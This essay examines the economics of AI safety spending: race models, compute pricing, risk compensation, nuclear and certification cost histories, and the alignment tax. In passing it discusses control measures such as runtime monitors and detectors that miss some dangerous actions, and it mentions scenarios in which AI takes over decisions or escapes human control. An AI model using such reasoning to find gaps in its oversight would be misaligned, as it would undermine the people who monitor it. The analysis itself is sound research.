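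He also assumes that the danger ends when developers finish the final system, possibly because such a system, if people still control it, could help them align its successors. Suppose instead that the final system remained dangerous and that safety research returned to its usual 5 percent share. Under the most cautious version of learn-then-replay, at its lowest workable productivity, the system would start with a hazard of about 0.025 a month, which would fall by about 6 percent a month as research continued. This hazard would total about 0.41 over time, raising the overall chance of catastrophe from 8 to 39 percent.

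## How does competition change what is spent?

A risk limit determines how much safety investment a technology needs, but developers decide how much they spend. A developer pays for all its own safety work, yet its rivals and the public get much of the benefit, because they avoid the disaster too. It also can't use the money it spends on safety to get ahead. Economists have modelled how developers respond to these incentives and, separately, how much a society should be willing to pay for safety.

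### A race between two developers

The political scientist Robert Trager and his colleagues have built several models in which developers trade safety against performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a version in which each developer buys compute and divides it between the two. Performance p and safety s depend on that division:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

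X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute that go to performance and safety. B and A measure how productive each kind of work is, and the exponents β and α measure how quickly results improve with more compute. Safety, s, is the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster, so an s of 19 means odds of 19 to 1, or a 95 percent chance of avoiding one.

The parameter θ (theta) sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer does more safety work. If θ is 0, better performance doesn't affect safety. A negative θ means better performance makes safety easier. This could happen where customers count safety as part of performance, as they might with self-driving cars.

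Each developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize if nobody causes a disaster, and a disaster harms every developer. In the main version of the model, each developer can cause a disaster independently, whether or not it wins.

Suppose two identical developers compete for a prize worth $1 billion, and a disaster would cost each of them $500 million. Let α and β both be 0.5, θ and B be 1, and A be 38. Neither developer can then gain by changing its own spending when each spends about $23 million on safety and $90 million on performance. Each spends a quarter as much on safety as on performance, so s is 38 × √0.25, or 19. Each developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the chance that at least one does is 9.8 percent.

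Both would be better off if they agreed to halve their performance spending:

| Performance spending | First developer's expected payoff | Second developer's expected payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both spend $90 million | $290 million | $290 million | 9.8% |
| Only the first halves it | $270 million | $382 million | 8.4% |
| Both halve it | $362 million | $362 million | 7.0% |

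If only the first developer cuts back, it loses $20 million and its rival gains $92 million. If both have cut back, either can gain by breaking the agreement. The example exaggerates the waste, because performance in this model only helps a developer beat its rival. In reality, better systems are also useful to customers.

### When expensive compute makes developers safer

Governments and chip suppliers can influence the price of compute. To find out how the price affects safety, substitute the formula for performance into the formula for safety:

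s = A × B^(−θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both amounts of compute by c, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). When θβ is greater than α, buying more of both makes the developer less safe. A higher price makes identical developers buy less of both, so it raises safety if and only if θβ is greater than α. Jensen and colleagues loosely describe this as performance outpacing safety.

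The same condition determines whether the safety tax rises with capability. To keep s constant, X_s must grow in proportion to X_p^(θβ/α). The tax rises when this exponent is greater than 1, which is exactly when θ is greater than α/β, as was the case for the third invented technology. In this model, expensive compute therefore makes identical developers safer if the safety tax function slopes upward and less safe if it slopes downward.

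Jensen and colleagues didn't prove the result. They solved the model by computer for many combinations of parameters and checked that it held. For two identical developers, algebra shows where it comes from. Let q be a developer's chance of winning, d its cost from a disaster as a fraction of the prize, and σ the chance that nobody causes one. At the best choice, an extra dollar on safety or performance brings in exactly a dollar, which gives these amounts, as fractions of the prize:

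safety spending = ασ(q + d) / (1 + s)

performance spending = βσ[q(1 − q) − θ(q + d) / (1 + s)]

Neither formula contains the price of compute. If the price doubles and s stays the same, developers spend the same money and get half as much compute. This multiplies their safety by 2^(θβ − α), and they adjust their spending in response. The table shows the chance of disaster after that adjustment. The value of A differs between the rows so that they all start at the same risk.

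| θ | Compute at half price | Original price | Compute at double price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.7% | 9.8% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 11.2% | 9.8% | 8.4% |

Even when the price rise helps, the developers undo part of the gain by moving some money from safety to performance. With θ at 2, doubling the price would improve each developer's odds of safety from 19 to 27 if spending stayed the same. With the shift in spending, the odds improve only to 22.

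Nobody has good estimates of these exponents for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that some measures of safety improve as a power law in compute, and that helpfulness and harmlessness in language models improve at similar rates as the models grow. Those measures mostly concern harmful answers, so they are weak evidence of how θ would behave for a system that could escape human control.

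### Subsidies for one developer

A subsidy to one developer also changes how close the race is. If a developer gets compute cheaply enough, its rivals can't compete, and it can win while spending heavily on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster as low as anyone likes, provided that a disaster leaves the developers worse off. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that valued performance for its own sake would use some of the cheap compute to increase performance.

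Smaller subsidies can increase the total risk, because giving one developer a modest advantage may lead its rival to cut safety to catch up. When safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance rises, helping the more productive developer is usually better than helping the one behind, because it relieves pressure on the leader. But in one example with a very high θ, giving no subsidy is best.

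Subsidising the developer that cares more about safety works if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy. If the two differ less, the subsidy may lead the less careful developer to cut safety by more than the careful one would if its rival were subsidised. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone isn't especially promising, and that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

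### Cheaper safety and greater risks

Safety research can reduce risk by less than expected, because developers respond by shifting spending from safety to performance. In the two-developer example with θ at 1, a discovery that makes safety work twice as productive would reduce the chance of disaster from 9.8 to 5.1 percent if spending stayed the same. But each developer cuts its safety spending from $23 million to $15 million and raises its performance spending from $90 million to $102 million. The chance of disaster therefore falls only to 6.4 percent, which means competition removes about 30 percent of the improvement.

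Economists call it risk compensation when people use a safer system more dangerously. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) reports that many later studies of other activities found little or no such effect, though the evidence for it from NASCAR racing is strong. Trammell argues that the effect can't be zero everywhere, since drivers would take more care if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at them. The effect may also appear too slowly for a study to detect.

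Trammell shows that compensation can be complete even without a rival. A developer chooses how far to push capability, C, after outsiders have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If there is no catastrophe, the outcome is worth C + k to the developer, where k is the value of life without the technology. A catastrophe is worth zero. The developer therefore maximises:

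(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

Setting the derivative to zero gives C = S − k. If S is less than k, the developer doesn't deploy. Otherwise, the chance of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)). The table gives that chance for three values of k, and for a case in which C can't exceed 30.

| Safety work S | k = 10 | k = 0 | k = −10 | k = 10, C at most 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 37% | 14% | 100% |
| 20 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 61% |
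| 40 | 47% | 37% | 29% | 47% |
| 100 | 41% | 37% | 33% | 74% |

If life without the technology is as bad as a catastrophe (k = 0), the developer uses every improvement in safety to increase capability, and the risk never changes. If life without it is better than a catastrophe, which Trammell considers the more typical case, safety work increases the risk, at first by leading the developer to deploy something it otherwise wouldn't have.

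The last column is closer to what happened with aircraft. If planes had kept crashing as often as the Wright brothers' first ones, hardly anyone would have flown, and there would have been fewer crashes overall. Once planes were widely used, more safety work made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from reckless flying.

Accepting a higher risk can make sense for the developer. In the first column, raising S from 20 to 100 increases the expected value of its choice from 12 to 41. The people who share the danger may get much less of the benefit, so they could reasonably prefer the lower risk.

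### How likely is full compensation?

Trammell's result applies only if the developer could build a more powerful system than it does. If it already builds the most powerful system it can, it can't respond to a safety improvement by building a more powerful one. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of Trager and colleagues' model, calls this limit the performance boundary. It finds that small safety improvements help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary. More careful companies have room to respond by taking greater risks, so only large improvements are sure to help. The group considers it highly unlikely in practice that a safety improvement would increase total risk, since the improvement would have to work at every level of performance and the race would have to take a particular form.

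Trammell also expects compensation to be only partial in most cases. Developers take time to respond, and until they do, the extra safety work lowers the risk. The result also depends on his formula for survival, though less than it may seem. In reply to a comment, he replaced the formula with 1 − C²/S. With k at zero, the developer then chooses C = √(S/3), and the chance of survival is two thirds however much safety work anyone does.

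In a 2024 exchange, one commenter objected that AI developers weren't showing any meaningful restraint for safety work to weaken, and that the world might stay "approximately full steam ahead" until the end. Trammell largely agreed about the present but thought restraint could become more important once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, mentioned earlier, is an example of restraint that cheaper safety could undo.

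The same commenter pointed out that much technical safety work also helps people agree on how dangerous a system is. If estimates differ widely, the developer most likely to go ahead is the one that underestimates the danger most, so work that narrows the differences can reduce risk even where compensation is strong. Another commenter thought developers and safety researchers disagree mainly about the facts, not about how much risk is worth taking. Trammell replied that this needn't change the logic. A developer that always thinks twice as much safety work has been done as actually has will choose a higher C, but more safety work still moves the risk in the same direction as it would without that mistake.

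These arguments favour some kinds of safety work over others. Making a moderately capable system safer does more good if it doesn't also make a far more dangerous system look acceptable. Developers can become more cautious when evaluations reveal a danger, or when they learn that past safety work achieved less than they believed. If a risk limit is enforced, cheaper safety lets developers go further only until they reach that limit.

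### How much is it worth spending?

Competition can explain why developers spend too little on safety, but not how much would be enough. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what safety is worth to people alive today. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was roughly 0.3 percent.

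People shouldn't necessarily spend as much as they would pay to remove a risk, because the money may not remove it. Jones assumes that AI carries a one-off 1 percent chance of extinction after ten years, and that spending can eliminate at most half of this risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. People choose what share of GDP to spend each year during those ten years, weighing lost consumption against a better chance of survival.

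The best share is 15.8 percent of GDP. Over ten years this adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which leaves 0.5^1.58, or a third, of the removable risk. The chance of extinction falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
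| Spending can eliminate only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Future people count as much as one more present population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best level of spending is below the baseline when safety work is much less effective, because the money buys too little, and also when it is much more effective, because less money is needed. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

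These figures are estimates of how much is worth spending, not of what it would cost to make AI safe. At the baseline, limiting the risk to 0.6 percent would require about 23 percent of GDP a year, well above what Jones finds worthwhile. No amount of spending could bring the risk below 0.5 percent, because spending can reduce only half of it. If spending a year's GDP removes less of the danger, meeting a given limit requires more spending, but the best share of GDP to spend can fall.

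The weakest input to Jones's model is the effectiveness of spending, which he assumes rather than measures. The model also has a single decision-maker, so nobody cuts safety to overtake a rival. In slides from July 2025, Jones lists both race dynamics and the evidence on effectiveness among his open questions. He also asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research, since others bear part of the risk that companies create.

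*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares scenarios in which AI takes over the main decisions in a fully automated economy. In the best one, the AI's goals match human flourishing and the economy grows about as fast as the stock of computers and robots, perhaps 20 to 30 percent a year. In others, people become extinct, either immediately or later. A planner acting for humanity decides how much risk to accept for faster growth and how much to spend to avoid that risk.

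They conclude that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might refuse to develop such AI if the risk can't be eliminated. This conclusion assumes that well-being approaches a maximum as consumption rises. If a year of life is worth 1 − 1/c, as in the earlier growth example, someone whose consumption c is 20 already has 95 percent of the greatest possible value, so they would accept at most a 5 percent risk of death even for unlimited wealth. Without such a maximum, enormous wealth can outweigh a large risk. In an earlier model by Jones, people whose well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption would accept a 33 percent chance of extinction for 10 percent annual growth, while more risk-averse people would accept 2 percent or less. The more risk-averse people would accept about 25 percent if AI also halved death rates, because they would then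 be trading one risk of dying for another.

Growiec and Prettner say that present spending on AI safety is far too low. Their case for spending more holds under a wide range of assumptions, but placing a high value on avoiding extinction justifies a particular research budget only if that research reduces the risk.

### Who should give up the compute?

A regulator that wants more safety research must decide what developers should do less of. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research. He uses the same 18-month scenario as before, in which customers start with 45 percent of compute.

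Customers lose something whether the compute comes from their share or from capability research. Taking it from their share gives them less service now but doesn't delay more capable systems. Taking it from capability research preserves their share, but they wait longer for better systems and for the compute that will become available when that research ends.

Gan lets customers lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months. He values services as the square root of the compute used to provide them, so the customers' share of compute can fall from 45 to about 35 percent (0.45 × 0.885²), and the safety share rises to about 15 percent. He then calculates how much hazard a little more safety compute would remove at those shares for each unit of service lost.

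| Source of extra safety compute | Customers get all the freed compute at the end | Customers get none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Moving a unit of compute to safety removes 25 percent more hazard if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. But taking compute from research also delays the end of development, so the better source depends on the share of all compute that customers will receive then. Customers lose a lot from the delay if that share is 95 percent, which makes it better to take the compute from them, but they lose little if their share stays at 45 percent, and capability research is then the better source. The two sources are equally good when the share is 63.5 percent.

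This threshold rises to 106.5 percent when the regulator allows customers to lose 34.5 percent of services. No customer share can reach that level, so capability research is always the cheaper source. It is also always cheaper if it starts with more than 64 percent of compute. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's 2026 figures, at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending went to something other than paying customers. If all of that compute counts as research, capability research would be the cheaper source.

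Whether safety work gets compute affects the risk more than where that compute comes from. At the 11.5 percent limit, taking compute only from customers, and more of it early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one more percentage point. If the initial risk is 25 percent, taking compute only from customers lowers it to 14 percent.

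These results assume one developer that follows the regulator's orders and has no aims of its own. As in Gan's earlier paper, a rival appears only as a deadline. A company acting alone would face a harder choice, because it could lose sales if it took compute from customers and lose its lead if it took compute from research.

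## What has safety cost in practice?

The safety tax is hard to measure because safety spending is usually mixed with other spending. A thicker wall in a nuclear plant may protect the public, support heavier equipment and satisfy an inspector, and it's hard to say how much of its price was for safety. Most real figures therefore measure something narrower than the tax, such as the price of a building, the fee for a certificate or the points a model loses on a test.

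### Nuclear power plants

American nuclear plants became far more expensive as utilities built more of them. A typical 1,000-megawatt reactor cost $150 million to $200 million in the early 1970s and about $3 billion by the mid-1980s, according to energy analyst Charles Komanoff's *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* (1985). He put the increase at about sixfold after inflation. Real costs rose by an average of 14 percent a year.

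Those figures cover construction and financing of the whole plant, not just safety. Comparing them with the cost of coal plants gives a rough idea of how much of the increase was specific to nuclear power, because builders of both faced the same inflation and interest rates. A nuclear plant cost 1.05 times as much as a coal plant in 1971 and 1.5 times as much in 1978. For plants built in the 1980s, the ratio averaged between 2 and 2.5, even though coal plants also had to add expensive pollution controls. Komanoff blames new and stricter safety requirements that enlarged the projects during construction, and managers who failed to cope with those requirements.

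He had already suggested a reason for the stricter requirements in a 1981 book. He argued that the number of plants has the strongest influence on the cost of any kind of power plant, because more plants do more harm to outsiders and more people live near one (summarised in Touran, 2020, *Economics of nuclear power*).

A limit on total risk would have this effect. Suppose that each of ten plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, so the country's risk is about 1 in 1,000. If the industry grows to 100 plants and the public accepts no more total risk, each plant has to become ten times safer. On the exponential schedule described earlier, that adds a fixed amount to the cost of each plant. On a power law with b equal to 1, it multiplies each plant's safety spending by ten and the whole industry's by 100. Because the industry's capability has grown only tenfold, and no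 single reactor has become more powerful, its safety tax is ten times as high.

The cost record is consistent with Komanoff's suggestion. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that the cost per unit of capacity rose by about 115 percent each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Published forecasts had assumed it would fall by 1 to 10 percent. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs that utilities had built in large numbers, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest, so new designs weren't the explanation.

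But total capacity grew steadily, so anything else that got worse over the same years would produce the same pattern. To find out which costs had risen, Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one standard plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72 percent of the increase. The database they used lists many reasons, including new safety rules, rework, designs that kept changing and low morale, but doesn't divide the increase among them. Indirect costs have also driven more recent overruns, according to an OECD study cited by the think tank IFP.

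Eash-Gates and colleagues did attempt such a division for the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with construction, about 30 percent to research and development, and the rest to workers becoming less productive for other reasons. In one survey, construction workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, got in one another's way or had conflicting schedules.

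Safety may account for more than 30 percent of that increase. A newer reactor design relies on natural air flow for cooling, so that the plant depends less on its operators in an emergency. The design required separate steel and concrete layers, and a steel shell five times as thick as before. The thicker shell was the largest cause of the increase after 1987, but Eash-Gates and colleagues count it as research and development because the new design had several purposes.

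These shares can't be turned into a safety tax for a whole plant, but they suggest how widely that tax could range. If safety accounted for all of the sixfold increase, it raised the cost of a $100 million plant to $600 million, a tax of 500 percent. If safety accounted for 30 percent of the increase, as direct interference did for the containment building, it added $150 million to a plant that would otherwise have cost $450 million, a tax of about 33 percent. The containment building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of the plant's total, so there is little reason to expect the same share in the rest of the plant.

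### Changing the rules during construction

Safety requirements that come late are especially expensive. *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, from the think tank AEI, cites a 2016 study by Lovering and colleagues that compared nuclear plants finished before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident with plants under construction at the time. The later group had a median cost 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build. These costs exclude interest, so AEI attributes the difference to physical rework and redesign. This resembles the catching-up cost described earlier, where a higher requirement applies to everything developers have already built.

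The accident probably explains less of the difference than the comparison suggests. At the 14 percent annual growth that Komanoff reports, costs would have risen 2.8-fold in about eight years anyway. Regulators had also been adding requirements for years, and the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

Retrofits, the improvements that utilities made to plants after building them, give a narrower measure. Touran, a nuclear engineer, reports that they added an average of 28 percent to capital costs. Three Mile Island accounted for 12 percent of that spending, other regulatory demands for 50 percent, and the utilities' own efforts to improve operations for 38 percent. Regulators therefore added 17 percent to capital costs, including about 3 percentage points because of the accident. This figure is closer to a safety tax than a plant's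 total price is, but it excludes the cost of safety features in the original design.

Some of the money also bought better performance. American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1985 and well over 90 percent by 2000. Touran says the improvements in quality and redundancy arguably paid for themselves. If they caused the whole increase in output, the capital cost per unit of electricity fell by about 15 percent, because a plant that cost 28 percent more produced 50 percent more electricity. This is the most favourable case, since better training and maintenance probably contributed too.

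Other evidence suggests that much of the American increase was avoidable. According to a study that Komanoff describes on his website, the cost of France's 58 reactors rose by only 3 to 4 percent a year, and building many identical reactors at the same time lowered their cost substantially. At 3.5 percent a year, costs would rise 1.6-fold in the time that American costs rose sixfold. If the French plants are about as safe, reactor safety can't have required most of the American increase.

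Komanoff has since become a supporter of nuclear power. In *Nuclear Power* (Komanoff 2026), he summarises a new paper he wrote with James Boucher, which forecasts that future American reactors will cost an average of $8,200 per kilowatt or less before interest. That is half the cost of the two reactors recently completed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. He blames Vogtle's cost on the owner's incompetence. The forecast is based mainly on plants from the 1980s, so it depends on builders repeating that experience.

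### The price of a security certificate

Nuclear costs cover both making a plant safe and proving that it is safe. The cost of proof alone is easier to see in software certification. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, laboratories test security products such as firewalls against their makers' claims. The standard has seven assurance levels. Higher levels require more documentation, analysis and testing, but they don't necessarily mean the product is more secure.

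GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report to the US Congress, examined the American programme. In its sample of evaluations at levels 2 to 4, each cost the vendor up to about $350,000 and took up to about 25 months. Prices depended on the laboratory as well as the level, and vendors paid extra if they asked for tests of features their customers didn't need.

The laboratory's bill was only part of the cost. Vendors spent an average of about six months preparing documents before testing could begin. Government staff then had to review each laboratory's work, and the Federal Register's *National Information Assurance Program* (2007) announced new fees for that review, which the 2006 prices would not have included. Some of the expense was one-off, since a vendor that kept its documents up to date could get its next product through the process more quickly and cheaply.

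Certification did uncover problems. Officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory found errors in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated. But if evaluators found a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could remove that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing the flaw. The certificate then covered less of the product, and buyers had to read the vendor's security claims to find out what it left out.

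GAO also found that the programme had never measured how effective it was. A certificate meant that a product met the claims made for it, not that it was secure. The assurance levels don't correspond to probabilities of failure, so nobody can use these prices to draw a risk contour. There are no commercial prices for the strictest assurance, because the National Security Agency itself had to test anything above level 4.

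Delay may have been a bigger burden than the fees. Of the 18 federal agencies that had bought certified products, 10 complained that the approved list didn't have the latest versions, and 7 said it lacked products they needed. A Cisco director interviewed in Nextgov's news report *GAO* (2006) said certification should take six months at most but commonly took 10 to 18. If a vendor replaces a product every two years and certification takes 18 months, each version has a certificate for only its last six months.

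Vendors could shorten the gap by starting evaluation before a product's release or by having evaluators check only what had changed since the last version. But the programme was also short of staff. The number of certified products grew from about 20 in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation, while the number of qualified government reviewers fell over the last year of that period. More money from vendors wouldn't have fixed this shortage quickly.

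### What safety training does to test scores

AI researchers have mostly measured lost performance, as a drop in test scores after safety training. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) reviews several of these measurements before developing a theory of them.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used people's ratings of language models' answers to train the models to follow instructions, and described the resulting losses on standard language tasks as minimal. Later work found that the losses vary a great deal from one ability to another. In 2025, Huang and colleagues reported that safety training harms reasoning more than other abilities, and Hu and colleagues found that it can also harm calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

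Methods that restrict what safety training can change inside a model seem to reduce the loss of capability. Mou and colleagues (2025) allowed training to make only a narrow set of adjustments and kept the loss within 1 percent. Niu and colleagues (2026) blocked changes along the directions that the model's measured capabilities use, and the loss was below 1 percent on most tests, with mathematics and coding as exceptions. Lin and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method, averaging the original model with the safety-trained one, and got the best compromise between safety and capability of the methods they compared.

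An average score can hide a loss that matters. If a model loses half a point on each of nine tests and eight points on a tenth, in mathematics, its average falls by only 1.25 points. For a company that sells a mathematics assistant, the mathematics test may be the only important one.

A small loss in performance also doesn't show that a model is safe enough. A training method that changed nothing would cause no loss and would leave every danger in place. To place a result on a risk contour, researchers would need to know the probability of disaster after training, which they can't infer from a 1 percent loss on ordinary tests. Measuring only the loss in performance also leaves out the money spent developing the method and the time spent checking whether it worked.

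### Why safety and performance might conflict

Young proposes a theory of why some abilities suffer more than others. A language model represents its input as a list of d numbers, which can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each ability to another. Training can move the model's representations by at most a distance B.

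Let α be the angle between the safety direction and a capability direction, and let ΔC be the change in capability. The largest safety gain, ΔS, that training can achieve is then:

ΔS = ΔC × cos α + sin α × √(B² − ΔC²)

Developers can make the model safer without affecting the capability when the directions are at right angles, but the two goals conflict when the angle is wider. The table shows the trade-off at 120 degrees, with B equal to 1.

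| Change in capability | Largest safety gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.866 |
| −0.10 | 0.912 |
| −0.25 | 0.964 |
| −0.50 | 1.000 |

Developers can get 87 percent of the possible safety gain without losing any capability. The last improvements in safety require the largest loss of capability. The first 0.10 of lost capability adds 0.046 to safety, but the final 0.25 adds only 0.036.

Young defines the alignment tax rate, τ, as the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the capability directions. With a single capability, τ is cos² α, where α is the angle between the safety and capability directions. If B is the maximum safety gain, the largest gain that leaves capability unchanged is B × √(1 − τ). This is 95 percent of the maximum when τ is 0.1 and 32 percent when τ is 0.9.

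Squaring the overlap removes its sign. The tax rate is therefore 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, even though training for safety at 60 degrees also increases capability. By Young's own formula, safety and capability rise together when the angle is close to zero, but Young writes that any gain in safety there reduces capability by almost as much. The severe conflict occurs close to 180 degrees, so researchers who want to predict a loss need to know the sign of the overlap as well as its size.

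### A cost that shrinks with model size

Young then asks how the tax rate changes as models get larger. Some capabilities inherently overlap with safety. For example, writing persuasively and writing manipulatively both require a sense of what readers believe and what will move them. Similarly, advanced chemistry includes much of the knowledge needed to make a dangerous compound. Young argues that this overlap comes from the data and the task, so it will also exist in larger models.

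Other overlaps are accidental. A model has to store more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features end up sharing some of the same space. If a direction is random, the square of its overlap with the safety direction averages 1/d, because the squares of all d components of the safety direction add up to 1. For m capabilities with only accidental overlap, the expected tax rate is approximately:

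τ = τ₀ + m/d

Suppose that τ₀, the part fixed by the data, is 0.02. The table compares a model that always has 100 accidental overlaps with one whose overlaps increase in proportion to its dimensions.

| Dimensions d | Tax rate with 100 overlaps | Tax rate with d/10 overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 4,000 | 0.045 | 0.120 |
| 16,000 | 0.026 | 0.120 |

In the middle column, the tax rate falls towards 0.02 but never goes below it. In the last column it doesn't fall, because new capabilities fill the larger model's extra space. Larger models can usually do more, so how fast capabilities accumulate matters as much as the number of dimensions.

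Researchers could test the theory by measuring the tax rate for each task in a family of models of different sizes. If the rate keeps falling as models grow, a larger model will largely solve the problem. If it levels off, developers will have to accept a trade-off or change what they are trying to achieve. Young hasn't run this experiment. The theory fits several earlier results, but Young acknowledges that many other models of the trade-off would too.

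Young claims that preserving a capability can ease a conflict between two safety goals, such as being harmless and being helpful. Suppose the two goals are at right angles, and a capability has an overlap of 0.5 with one and −0.5 with the other. Training can improve both goals by 0.71, whether or not the capability has to stay the same. Young's formula gives 0.82 with the restriction because it expresses the gain as a fraction of the largest gain still possible, which has dropped to 0.87, and 0.82 × 0.87 is 0.71. A restriction can't give developers an option they didn't already have, but in this example it doesn't reduce either gain.

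Young states other limits of the theory. It assumes that safety and capability change linearly, at least for small changes to a model. It describes average behaviour, but attackers look for the worst case, and Young expects safety against them to require giving up more capability. It also takes the safety direction as given. If researchers have picked a direction that only makes a model sound cautious, they can move the model along it with little loss of capability but without making it any safer.

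The safety tax can also rise while the tax rate falls. Young's formula gives the performance a model loses for a given change, but not how large a change is needed to stay within a risk limit. If a more capable model needs ten times as much safety work to stay within the limit, the total tax can rise even though each step reduces performance less.

### What a pause costs

Safety measures can also cause delays, which test scores don't measure. These delays became visible in 2026, when OpenAI paused its biggest training run and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. How much a company loses by pausing depends largely on what it does with its computers in the meantime.

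Suppose a company spends $12 billion a year on compute and pauses a training run that would use a quarter of it. If those computers stand idle for three weeks, the company wastes about $173 million, or 1.4 percent of its yearly compute budget. If it uses them to serve customers or run other experiments, it wastes much less, and the main drawback is that the new model arrives three weeks later.

That delay may cost little if the model stays on sale for just as long. But if a rival's next model will make it obsolete on a fixed date, the company permanently loses three weeks of profit, which would be about $350 million at $500 million a month. Withholding a model can cost far more, because the company has already paid to train it and earns nothing from it until release.

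Neither figure counts as safety investment (S), because a pause reduces later risk only if people use the time to improve or test their safeguards. A company could lose $350 million in a three-week pause without fixing any of its safety problems, while $35 million spent on research in the same three weeks could fix one.

Figures for total spending don't show how much companies invest in safety either. Gan's estimate of the compute Anthropic uses for anything other than serving paying customers, for example, doesn't separate safety research from work on more powerful models. Counting staff would raise the same difficulty, because an engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both safety and the product.

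### Concentrating the cost on risky tasks

A very expensive safeguard may be affordable if developers use it rarely. Let f be the fraction of the work that gets the safeguard, and let k be how many times more expensive it makes that work. The total cost rises by:

f × (k − 1)

In *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, Ozzie Gooen argues that competition rules out expensive safeguards mainly if developers have to apply them to everything. If safeguards make 1 percent of tasks cost ten times as much, the total cost rises by 9 percent.

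He suggests several ways to spend the extra money. A developer could run additional checks while the system works, some of which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has studied. It could also use a different model for dangerous work, one that people have examined more thoroughly or designed to be easier to understand. Some decisions in AI development might even be reserved for systems that a government has approved. The expensive system could also help train cheaper ones by judging their behaviour.

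The calculation assumes developers know which actions are dangerous. Suppose 0.1 percent of actions are dangerous and a detector catches 95 percent of them. The table shows the effect of also flagging some harmless actions, if each flagged action costs 100 times as much as an unflagged one.

| Harmless actions flagged | All actions flagged | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.095% | 9.4% |
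| 0.1% | 0.195% | 19% |
| 2% | 2.09% | 207% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 998% |

Dangerous actions are so rare that harmless actions flagged by mistake account for most of the cost, even when the error rate is small. If a detector flags 2 percent of harmless actions, about 95 of every 100 flagged actions are harmless. Running the detector on every action adds to the cost.

The dangerous actions that the detector misses limit how much the safeguard can achieve. If the safeguard makes each flagged action 100 times less likely to cause a disaster, and all dangerous actions are equally risky, the total risk falls only 17-fold. Even a perfect safeguard could reduce it no more than 20-fold, because the detector misses 5 percent of dangerous actions. Spending more on flagged actions therefore can't meet a risk limit that requires a larger reduction, just as adding backup pumps can't prevent a failure that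 disables all the pumps at once.

Gooen's other solution is to arrange the work so that the dangerous part stays small. Companies already give only a few trusted employees direct access to their bank accounts, and everyone else has to submit a request. An AI company could do the same with important databases or with the training of its most advanced models. The expensive system would handle everything in the restricted area, so the company wouldn't have to judge each action separately.

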